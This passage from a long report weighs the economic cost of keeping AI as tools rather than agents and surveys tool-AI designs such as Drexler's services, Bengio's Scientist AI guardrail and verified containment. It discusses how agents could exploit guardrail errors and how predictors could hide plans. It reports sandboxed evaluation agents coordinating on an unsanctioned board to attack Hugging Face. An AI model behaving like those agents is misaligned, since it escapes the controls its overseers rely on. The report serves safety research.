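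| Treatments for single-gene diseases such as sickle cell | Within reach | Scientists know the cause and can already edit genes |
| Better treatment of heart disease, diabetes and obesity | Within reach | Effective drugs exist, and deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half |
| Faster clinical trials | Partly within reach | Governments can change the rules, but some outcomes take years to appear |
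| Less poverty | Partly within reach | Money and politics matter more than invention |
| A 95% fall in cancer deaths | Delayed, perhaps by decades | Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and data on how tumours change are scarce |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's | Delayed | The cause is unclear and the disease develops slowly |
| Cures for most mental illness | Delayed | Biologists don't know the causes and lack good measurements |
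| A century of biology in a decade | May need more than tools | It relies on millions of AI researchers working without close direction |
| Simulated patients that replace most trials | May need more than tools | Nobody has the data, and collecting it could take a generation |
| A lifespan of 150 years | May need more than tools | It may be biologically impossible, and proof would take decades |

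## How much economic growth would be given up?

Without autonomous AI, cures would come more slowly and incomes would be lower. The most direct estimate of the lost income comes from Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many copies as they can afford. Sytsma chose these as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

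### One difference between two economies

In Tool World, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, is:

Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

Y is GDP, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, and A is the stock of useful knowledge, which makes every worker more productive. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, and 1% more workers or knowledge raises it by about 0.65%. In Agent World the equation becomes:

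Y = K^α · (A · (L + ωN))^(1−α)

N is the number of AI agents at work, and ω, which ranges from 1 to 10, is the number of people each agent can replace. Setting N to zero gives the Tool World equation again.

Knowledge grows through research:

dA/dt = λ · R · A^φ

R is research effort, and λ is a constant chosen so that productivity starts out growing at 0.9% a year, close to its recent rate. The exponent φ is 0.45, although it can shift slightly as agents take over research. Because φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. Each time knowledge doubles, it takes about 46% more research effort to keep knowledge growing at the same percentage rate. (Sytsma's explanation of φ fits a slightly different formula, which would give 37%.)

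The two worlds also differ in who does the research. With H human researchers and M AI researchers, the effort is:

- Tool World: R = (1 + p) · H
- Agent World: R = H + q · M

Here p is the boost a researcher gets from AI tools, between 10% and 90%, and q is the number of human researchers one AI researcher is worth, between 1 and 20. Tools make researchers more productive without adding to their number, so growth in Tool World depends on a human population that grows by only 0.5–0.7% a year. In Agent World, companies spend part of their output on computing to run more agents, and those agents produce more output to spend on computing. Computing also gets 15% cheaper each year, until it costs 1% of its 2025 price.

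### The size of the gap

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The gap in annual growth between the two worlds averages 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. Over 20 years, a steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World about 2.1 times as rich as the other (1.038^20), and a steady gap of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. Yet Sytsma reports an average ratio of about 3.6.

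The average is higher because compounding magnifies the fastest runs. If there were only two runs, one with no gap and one with a gap of 7.6 points, the average gap would be 3.8 points, but the GDP ratios would be 1 and 4.3, which average about 2.7. In a few of Sytsma's runs, Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer, and a single ratio of 1,000 among 1,000 runs would add 1 to the average.

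The figure of 1.7 is therefore a better guide to a typical run. Growing at 2% a year, Tool World would reach that level of output about 25 years late, around 2070. By 2045 its economy would still be nearly 50% larger than in 2025, and output per person would be about a third larger.

Two uncertain numbers explain most of the variation between runs. One is how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000 because there is no direct evidence. The other is the share of GDP that society invests in computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts current US spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% from 2025 to 2032, and estimates that IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI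 campus. Investment is therefore well above the bottom of Sytsma's range but far from the top.

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and computing was scarce. Tool World's lead is partly due to the research equations, which don't give Agent World's human researchers the boost p from tools, so Tool World does more research if there are few enough agents. A real economy with agents could keep its tools as well, so these runs are weak evidence that an economy with only tools could ever grow faster.

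Sytsma also finds that agents make little difference until they do most of the research. When agents were less than a quarter of all researchers, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they were 90% or more, the advantage by 2045 was much larger, though Sytsma gives it as more than 15, 25 and 30 points in different places. This is weak evidence against a compromise that allows a few agents, because no government set the share of agents in these runs. The share was high where agents were cheap and productive, which would have sped up growth anyway. The runs don't show what would happen if a country with excellent agents limited them to half of its research.

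### What the model leaves out

Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, since the model ties Tool World's growth, but not Agent World's, to the human population. The model also slows Tool World in a less obvious way, by including AI tools only in the research equation, when researchers are 0.5% of the workforce at the start. The output equation has no term for a nurse, accountant or programmer who works faster with AI.

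Sytsma cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14–60% across a range of jobs, but uses it only to set how much AI boosts research. If tools made every worker 20% more productive, output would rise by about 13% (1.2^0.65 ≈ 1.13), even before companies invested more. That is more than four times the 3% gain from AI in Tool World by 2045.

Tool World is also stricter than most real proposals. Tegmark's strategy would allow self-driving cars, which replace drivers, so N would not be zero.

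Agent World, meanwhile, assumes unusually favorable conditions. Its agents reliably do what people want, displaced workers move smoothly into other activities, and neither political opposition nor a shortage of electricity interferes. Sytsma also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, so each agent counts for the same number of workers no matter how many agents there already are. Most of these assumptions widen the gap, so even the median of 2.6 points probably overstates the growth that a typical tool-only plan would give up by 2045. The median could still be too low if agents turned out to be far more capable than Sytsma's ranges allow.

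### Bottlenecks or explosive growth

The assumption of perfect substitution matters a great deal. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that an economy's tasks depend on one another. An airline with unlimited free software still needs aircraft, crews and runways. They express this as:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

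Y_i is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Whenever σ is below 1, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link. If AI made a share s of the economy infinitely productive, GDP would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is the same as Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast step. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at a σ of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP to represent all the mental work that AI could do. Making that third infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19% at a σ of 0.3 (their draft gives 18%). At the same σ, making 95% of tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by only about 3.6, which happens to match Sytsma's average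 ratio.

These results are sensitive to σ. At 0.75, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would more than triple GDP.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate two paths for automation. If it continues as it has since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. On this second path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

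They simulate an economy in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks and another in which machines eventually take over everything, which is close to, though not the same as, comparing tools with agents. If automation follows its historical pattern, the two economies look the same for about 75 years. A rule that people must approve important decisions would deliberately create weak links, and this result suggests that such a rule could slow growth very little for decades. It would slow growth more if it reserved for people tasks that machines do well, such as research, or if automation moved at the speed of the computer industry.

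Others expect the weak links to disappear much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% annual growth by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) let users explore how AI investment and automation could produce very rapid growth.

Sytsma's equations show how this could happen. In Tool World, doubling the stock of machines and buildings raises output by only 27%, because there are no extra workers to use them. If agents do nearly all the work, companies can double the agents along with the machines, which doubles output. If knowledge is also growing, each round of investment produces more than the last, and growth accelerates.

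In 2024, Acemoglu, one of the economists who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, made one of the lowest estimates. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average saving per task. Sytsma quotes his estimate as 0.10–0.16 percentage points of extra growth a year, close to Tool World's 0.2. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. Both calculations predate the AI agents of 2026, which can take over much longer tasks.

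*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds that forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. The difference in projected US output would approach a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

Economists as a group are closer to the low end. In a survey published by April 2026, they expected US growth to stay near its historical trend until 2030, according to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They gave extremely rapid AI progress by then a 14% chance, and might give it a higher one after the autumn's breakthroughs. Even when asked to assume this progress would happen, they predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

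### What AI has added so far

AI's measurable contribution to the US economy so far has come mainly from data centre construction and a stock market boom, not from people using AI. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the surge in construction and equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, the surge had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brought the total to 0.6%. Both figures are increases in the level of GDP, not in its annual growth. They are small because Furman assumes that about three-quarters of this spending on construction and equipment goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP.

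An earlier calculation by Furman seemed to show a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's estimate that US growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman subtracted the investment but did not account for the imports that came with it, or for how interest rates and other spending would have changed without it.

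Productivity is a better measure of what people gain from using AI. Furman calls the signs of improvement "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small effects on productivity across the economy. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI, and note that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all.

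Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that companies first bear the cost of reorganising around a new technology, and that the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 was the start of the benefits. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a reason to doubt this. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a measure that allows for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment grew by just 0.07%.

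These figures are evidence against Jones and Tonetti's computer-speed scenario, in which growth starts at 4.2% a year. They can't show whether tools or agents would produce more growth in the long run, because in most of Sytsma's runs Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to start growing noticeably faster.

### What the extra growth is worth

Sytsma also calculates that, to make up for its lower output, Tool World's safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, as a one-off total for the whole period to 2045. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few runs with very high growth. If the gap in output continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times a year's GDP.

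*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values an American life at about $10 million, using the standard method of measuring what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. US GDP is roughly $90,000 per person, so Sytsma's range to 2045 is $108,000 to $252,000 per person, the value of avoiding a 1.1–2.5% chance of death. By this measure, avoiding a 3% risk that agents would kill everyone would be worth more than all the extra output to 2045, even without counting future generations.

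Most plans would delay powerful agents, not give them up for good. In Sytsma's median run, letting agents start to multiply a year earlier is worth 60% of a year's GDP. But the calculation shifts the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. By the same method, an economy growing at 2% with no agents would gain about 20% of a year's GDP. Delaying agents by a year therefore costs closer to 40%, which is still enough to tempt a country to break the limit.

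Jones asks the opposite question, which is how much risk of extinction society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to a rate g but carries a chance δ of killing everyone each year. AI is worth using as long as g/δ exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American that value is about 6. If AI delivers 10% growth, society should go ahead at a risk of 1% a year, where the ratio is 10, but stop immediately at a risk of 2%, where the ratio is 5.

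How long society should accept the 1% annual risk depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however high income rises, and society should stop after four and a half years.

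A second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept, compared with a world that grows at 2% without AI:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 3, even infinite income is not worth a 3% risk. Longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. But Jones's comparison assumes that nobody would live longer without the risky AI. If narrow AI tools alone halved the death rate, his formula would give an acceptable risk of only about 4.3% when γ is 2, instead of 29%. The economic case for risking superintelligence therefore depends mostly on cures that those tools could not deliver.

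*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that AI's dangers could arrive sooner than most of its benefits. Rapid growth requires machines to take over nearly every task, because the tasks they can't do hold back the rest, while an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made the economy much richer. If the benefits do arrive later, society could spend the early years making AI safer and give up relatively little growth.

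## How can a capable system be built so that it stays a tool?

Most of the benefits of a tool-only world would come from systems that are general and highly capable but act only under human direction. They are hard to build because general models pick up abilities their developers never asked for. Designers have tried restricting what a system knows, how much it can do per request, what its training rewards, and which of its outputs can reach the outside world.

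### Restricting what a system knows

The simplest method is to train on one kind of data. Biohub's protein model, ESMFold2, was trained on protein sequences, so it cannot plan a cyberattack or flatter a user. Companies have built such systems for years, and this approach offers the strongest protection against unwanted goals. But narrow systems cannot draw on the links between distant fields that general models used in the proofs of 2026. Narrow training also does little to prevent misuse within the domain, since a model that designs proteins could help someone design a toxin.

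Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a general model and keep the rest. In the 2025 Deep Ignorance experiment, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out texts related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 further training steps meant to teach them the missing material. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so a filtered model with access to a search engine might look it up.

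Filtering training data works better for removing specific facts than general skills. A developer can recognise a paper about making a virus more dangerous and delete it. But examples of planning and persuasion appear in novels, emails, legal arguments and computer code, and deleting them all would leave little to train on. Filtering can therefore make a general model less useful to a bioterrorist, but it probably can't stop the model from working as an agent.

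### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a particular kind of task, as an alternative to the single goal-pursuing mind that studies of superintelligence usually describe. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as delivering bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

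A drug company might use one service to propose 1,000 molecules, another to spend an hour of computing time predicting which are toxic, and a third to plan how to make the best ten. Chemists would decide which results to pass from one service to the next. None of the services would have the job of getting a drug to market, so none would gain anything by acquiring money or resisting shutdown. Some services could be agents, as long as each had a fixed task and budget.

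The drawback is that nobody can hand over an open-ended job such as "run my company". People have to divide the job into tasks, check the results and pass on whatever the next service needs. This takes time, and a single system with access to the whole job might find connections that people miss.

Parts of Drexler's design are now common in software. A company can send a language model one request, cap the length of the answer, and use conventional code to determine the next step. But Drexler wrote before large language models were widely used, and many of today's services run on the same few general models. The limits are in the surrounding software, which a customer can change.

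The full design also goes further than a tool-only world could allow. Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), argue that AI research is a set of tasks, so services could automate it and produce ever better services. In Drexler's account, a comprehensive set of services would provide the generality that the "G" in AGI stands for. By Aguirre's standard, the whole collection could then be superintelligent. A tool-only world could use the bounded services but would have to stop them from automating their own improvement.

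### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to keep a single general system but train it without goals. He and his colleagues proposed this design, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It combines a world model that proposes explanations with an inference part that answers questions with probabilities. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from donors.

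*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It limits the first two but not intelligence. It also sets no limit on generality, so the resulting system would resemble what Aguirre calls an oracle.

In the current version, an Explainer proposes explanations and a Predictor assigns the probabilities. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* and the technical paper behind it describe a process with four steps:

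1. Software labels the training data. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat".
2. The Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. To explain why someone made a claim, it also has to estimate whether the claim is true, which discourages it from merely imitating people.
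3. For harder questions, the Explainer suggests intermediate statements that might matter. The Predictor gives each a probability and combines them into an answer.
4. Ordinary code called the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, then releases or withholds it.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make it true. An AI rewarded for forecasts that come true could likewise learn to bring about what it predicts. The Predictor's training scores it only on a fixed set of past data, which its answers can't change.

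### A worked example

The Predictor can check actions that another AI proposes. Suppose a coding agent proposes installing a security patch at a hospital tonight, and the hospital has defined harm as its patient records going offline tomorrow. The Explainer suggests checking whether the records system depends on an old login method that the patch removes. The Predictor gives this a 10% chance. If it is true, the patch has a 60% chance of taking the records offline, and if it is false, the chance is 1%. The overall risk is:

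0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069

Doing nothing carries a 2% risk, because attackers might exploit the hole that the patch would close. The guardrail compares the two risks with a formula from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*:

Δ = logit P(harm | action) − logit P(harm | no action), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a threshold that people have chosen, here 0.5:

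| Option | Risk of harm | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2% | – | – |
| Install the patch now | 6.9% | 1.29 | Block |
| Install it after an engineer confirms that nothing uses the old login | 1% | 0 | Allow |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the system could help without acting, by identifying the fact that matters most so that an engineer can check it. Blocking the patch is also risky because it leaves the hole open. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

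Sometimes the answer itself is dangerous. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. The scaffold therefore returns "noprediction".

The formula responds to relative changes in small risks. A rise from one in a million to three in a million gives a Δ of about 1.1, almost the same as a rise from 1% to 3%. The paper sets a minimum probability to keep the formula finite. Setting this minimum low could cause the guardrail to block many harmless actions, while setting it high could hide a growing risk of catastrophe.

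### How strong is the guarantee?

Bengio and colleagues also try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even with the guardrail in place. Their main result is:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers fall short of the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

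They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes in the same direction. For example, a mental-health chatbot might cause serious harm only if its guardrail let through 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

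The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would probably be far from independent, because the same network makes every judgment. One misunderstanding about vulnerable people could cause thousands of errors at once. If a single flaw caused every error, the share would go back up to 1%. Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system, and the paper accepts that tests could disprove a low value of R but couldn't confirm one on their own.

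The guarantee also covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the guarantee doesn't extend to deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero is at an early stage. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the software that labels the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves much of the experimental testing for later. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

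Bengio described the next steps in an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out. LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also retrain larger existing models in the new way. This loses the mathematical guarantee but is much cheaper than training a full-size model from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars.

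Bengio expects such a model to be at least as capable as today's, because it would reason more carefully about causes. That is plausible, but LawZero has yet to demonstrate it at scale. Even if he is right, the model can't learn from the effects of its answers until its developers retrain it, and the guardrail may refuse many questions in fields with little evidence. Running a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would also roughly double the computation needed.

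### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Aguirre want developers of powerful systems to quantify the risk for regulators. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes what a developer would need to do this: a specification of what the system must not do, a model of how its actions affect the world, and a verifier that uses the model to check that the system meets the specification.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the specification might be that a patient's blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar. The verifier would produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

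The result is only as good as the first two parts. If the world model leaves out exercise, the proof can be flawless and the patient can still collapse after a run. A rough limit on the real risk is:

P(harm) ≤ P(failure in the model) + P(the model is wrong) + P(the specification misses the harm)

If the verifier proves that the first term is below one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something vital, the developer can promise only that the total risk is about 1%. More computing won't lower that figure unless it also improves the model or the specification.

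Researchers can't yet ensure that the strongest general models stay tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how such systems would behave, though it supported further work. Nobody has a mathematical description of what a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters will do in every situation.

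Proving things about the software around a model is more practical. *Containment Verification* (2026) treats the model as able to output any action its interface allows, and gives a computer-checked proof that the surrounding code still enforces a safety rule. Such a proof might show, for example, that the code blocks every command to delete a file outside one folder. The proof doesn't depend on the model's aims or ability, so it would still hold for a much smarter model. It does assume that the events in the proof match what the real computer does.

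This approach may advance quickly, since AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. But people must state the rule precisely. "Send emails only to these ten addresses" is easy to formalise, but "don't manipulate the recipients" isn't. A system limited to actions with provable rules would be safe in a narrow sense but couldn't do much of the work people want from a general assistant.

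Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm wherever people and society are involved. He proposes instead to describe harm in ordinary language and let the Predictor consider several interpretations. If an action is dangerous under one plausible interpretation, the estimated risk goes up. People still have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk to accept.

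### Turning a predictor into an agent

Karnofsky's critics thought it would be easy to turn a tool into an agent, and a good general predictor would make it even easier. A programmer could write a loop that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to pick the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and starts again. Companies would have commercial reasons to write that loop.

Bengio accepts the point and intends to build such an agent himself. In his plan, the same network would estimate whether an action would achieve the user's goal and whether it would cause harm. But an extensive search can find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

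Bengio proposes training the planner and the guardrail together, so that the planner doesn't learn to exploit cases where the guardrail is unreliable. The guardrail would also estimate its own uncertainty and reject actions it couldn't judge. The plan is reasonable, but if it succeeded, it would produce a safer agent rather than a tool. Bengio also acknowledges that an owner could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, and he calls for international agreements as well as technical safety.

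Verified containment protects more directly, because a planning loop inside the boundary could take only permitted actions. But whoever controls the computer can move the model outside that boundary. Each of these designs therefore needs secure models and rules about who may modify them.

### Planning inside a predictor

Planning might also arise without anyone writing a loop. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a network has to work out which moves are good, which takes some ability to plan. Training might accidentally produce a network that uses this ability to choose answers that lead to a particular outcome.

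Earlier researchers had the same worry about oracles. Bengio thinks they assumed that training would reward an oracle for accurate forecasts. Such an oracle could lie now to get more computing power, or simplify the world so that its later forecasts came true. The most convincing part of his reply is that training on fixed past data removes that reward.

It doesn't rule out an accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either reveal its aims in the Explainer's statements or have to keep making coordinated errors, which training penalises. Bengio adds in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

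Rarity alone is weak protection. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The argument depends on whether networks that learn to predict accurately also tend to learn to steer the world. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think they don't, but they have to assume that C is small. They also admit that a network could encode beliefs it never expresses in words, so its explanations might be incomplete.

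### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

A system can be dangerous even if every part passes its own test. One service might find weaknesses in software, another write code and a third send messages. Each has legitimate uses, but together they could carry out a cyberattack.

Drexler's structure gives people a chance to notice this, because they decide how to combine the services. That protection weakens as the number of services grows and software takes over combining them.

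Scientist AI has a similar problem when small risks add up over time. In the hospital example, the guardrail would allow any action with a Δ just under 0.5. If the effects of twenty such actions simply added up, the total would be just under 10. That would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget, divided among the individual decisions. They leave the details, and the case of several Predictors interacting, to future work.

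AI agents have already worked together in ways their developers didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the year's incidents included coordination towards goals that nobody had specified.

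The attack is good evidence that developers can't assume the parts of a system will stay separate. It isn't a clear example of safe parts going wrong together, because nobody had shown that these agents were safe individually. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI alongside independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. In a tool-only world, a regulator would therefore have to test the combinations people use, and retest them whenever someone connected a new part.

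## Would people keep control of tools that outperform them?

Even if engineers can build a system that stays a tool, its owner may prefer to let it act alone. People may also keep formal control but approve whatever the software proposes. Researchers have argued about both possibilities since 2012, when Karnofsky distinguished tools, which display a plan, from agents, which carry it out. Much evidence has since come from chess, medicine and the AI market.

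### The case against tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argues that a tool able to plan better than people would need much the same safety work as an agent, though he does not claim that agents are safer. His reason is that a program has to solve four hard problems to show the user a plan: understanding what the user wants, predicting what each action would do, finding good plans without checking every possible one, and explaining its choice.

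The hardest part for the person in charge may be understanding the tool's reasons. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool had recommended a DNA sequence in 2012 because the resulting protein would cure cancer, nobody could have checked even how the protein would fold. Biologists can now check the fold with AlphaFold, but that means trusting a second machine.

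Programmers might try to fix this by rewarding the tool for forecasts that users understand and that come true. Yudkowsky borrows a reader's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool predicts certain death soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and eliminates the disease at no cost.

That failure requires a program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps doesn't do this, and Bengio designed Scientist AI's training to avoid it. Chatbots come closer to this, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, notes that raters easily fall for fluent but wrong answers.

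In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggests that a tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. He reasons that a good plan makes the best use of everything the owner has, and that the owner's most useful possession may be the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might just lead the owner to consult the tool about everything and always take its advice.

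One reader objected that a tool with a limited job, such as planning how to make a million paperclips and then stop, would have no use for an agent with a lasting goal. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. So far this argument covers only a toy example, and a person would still have to accept the plan. Another reader raised a concern that has held up better, asking how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

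Gwern expects people to take those steps because agents make more money. By Amdahl's law, if human approval takes up half the time of each decision at a high-speed trading firm, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and a competitor without human approval can go much faster. Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to get somewhere, and a self-driving car takes them there.

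A company may choose an agent over a person even if the agent makes somewhat worse decisions, as long as it is cheap and fast enough.

### Do agents learn better?

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. A tool trained on a fixed dataset learns from whatever its makers collected, which usually includes many near-duplicates and few of the cases that are hard for it. AlphaGo began by learning to predict human players' moves, which brought it to about professional standard. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that didn't appear in any of the human games in its data.

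Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose at which a drug works, to the nearest milligram, between 0 and 1,000 mg, and each test gives a clear yes or no. Testing doses at random would take on the order of 1,000 tests. Starting at 500 mg and halving the remaining range each time takes 10, since 2^10 = 1,024. The number of tests needed to get the error down to ε is proportional to 1/ε with random testing and to log(1/ε) with halving.

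But the laboratory doesn't need an agent for this. The software can suggest ten doses, and a chemist can approve each one. Human approval becomes an obstacle only when there are thousands or millions of choices, as there are while a model is training. Many of the actions on Gwern's list are choices of this kind, such as which examples to train on next or how long to compute before answering. They affect nothing outside the computer, so a limit like Aguirre's, which applies only to actions with real-world relevance, would still allow them.

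Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent that only gives advice is a tool, so the agent's options include all of the tool's, and extra options can't make the best result worse. If T is the set of ways a tool can behave, A is the set of ways an agent can behave, and V(x) is the value of behaving in way x, then:

max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T, because A contains T

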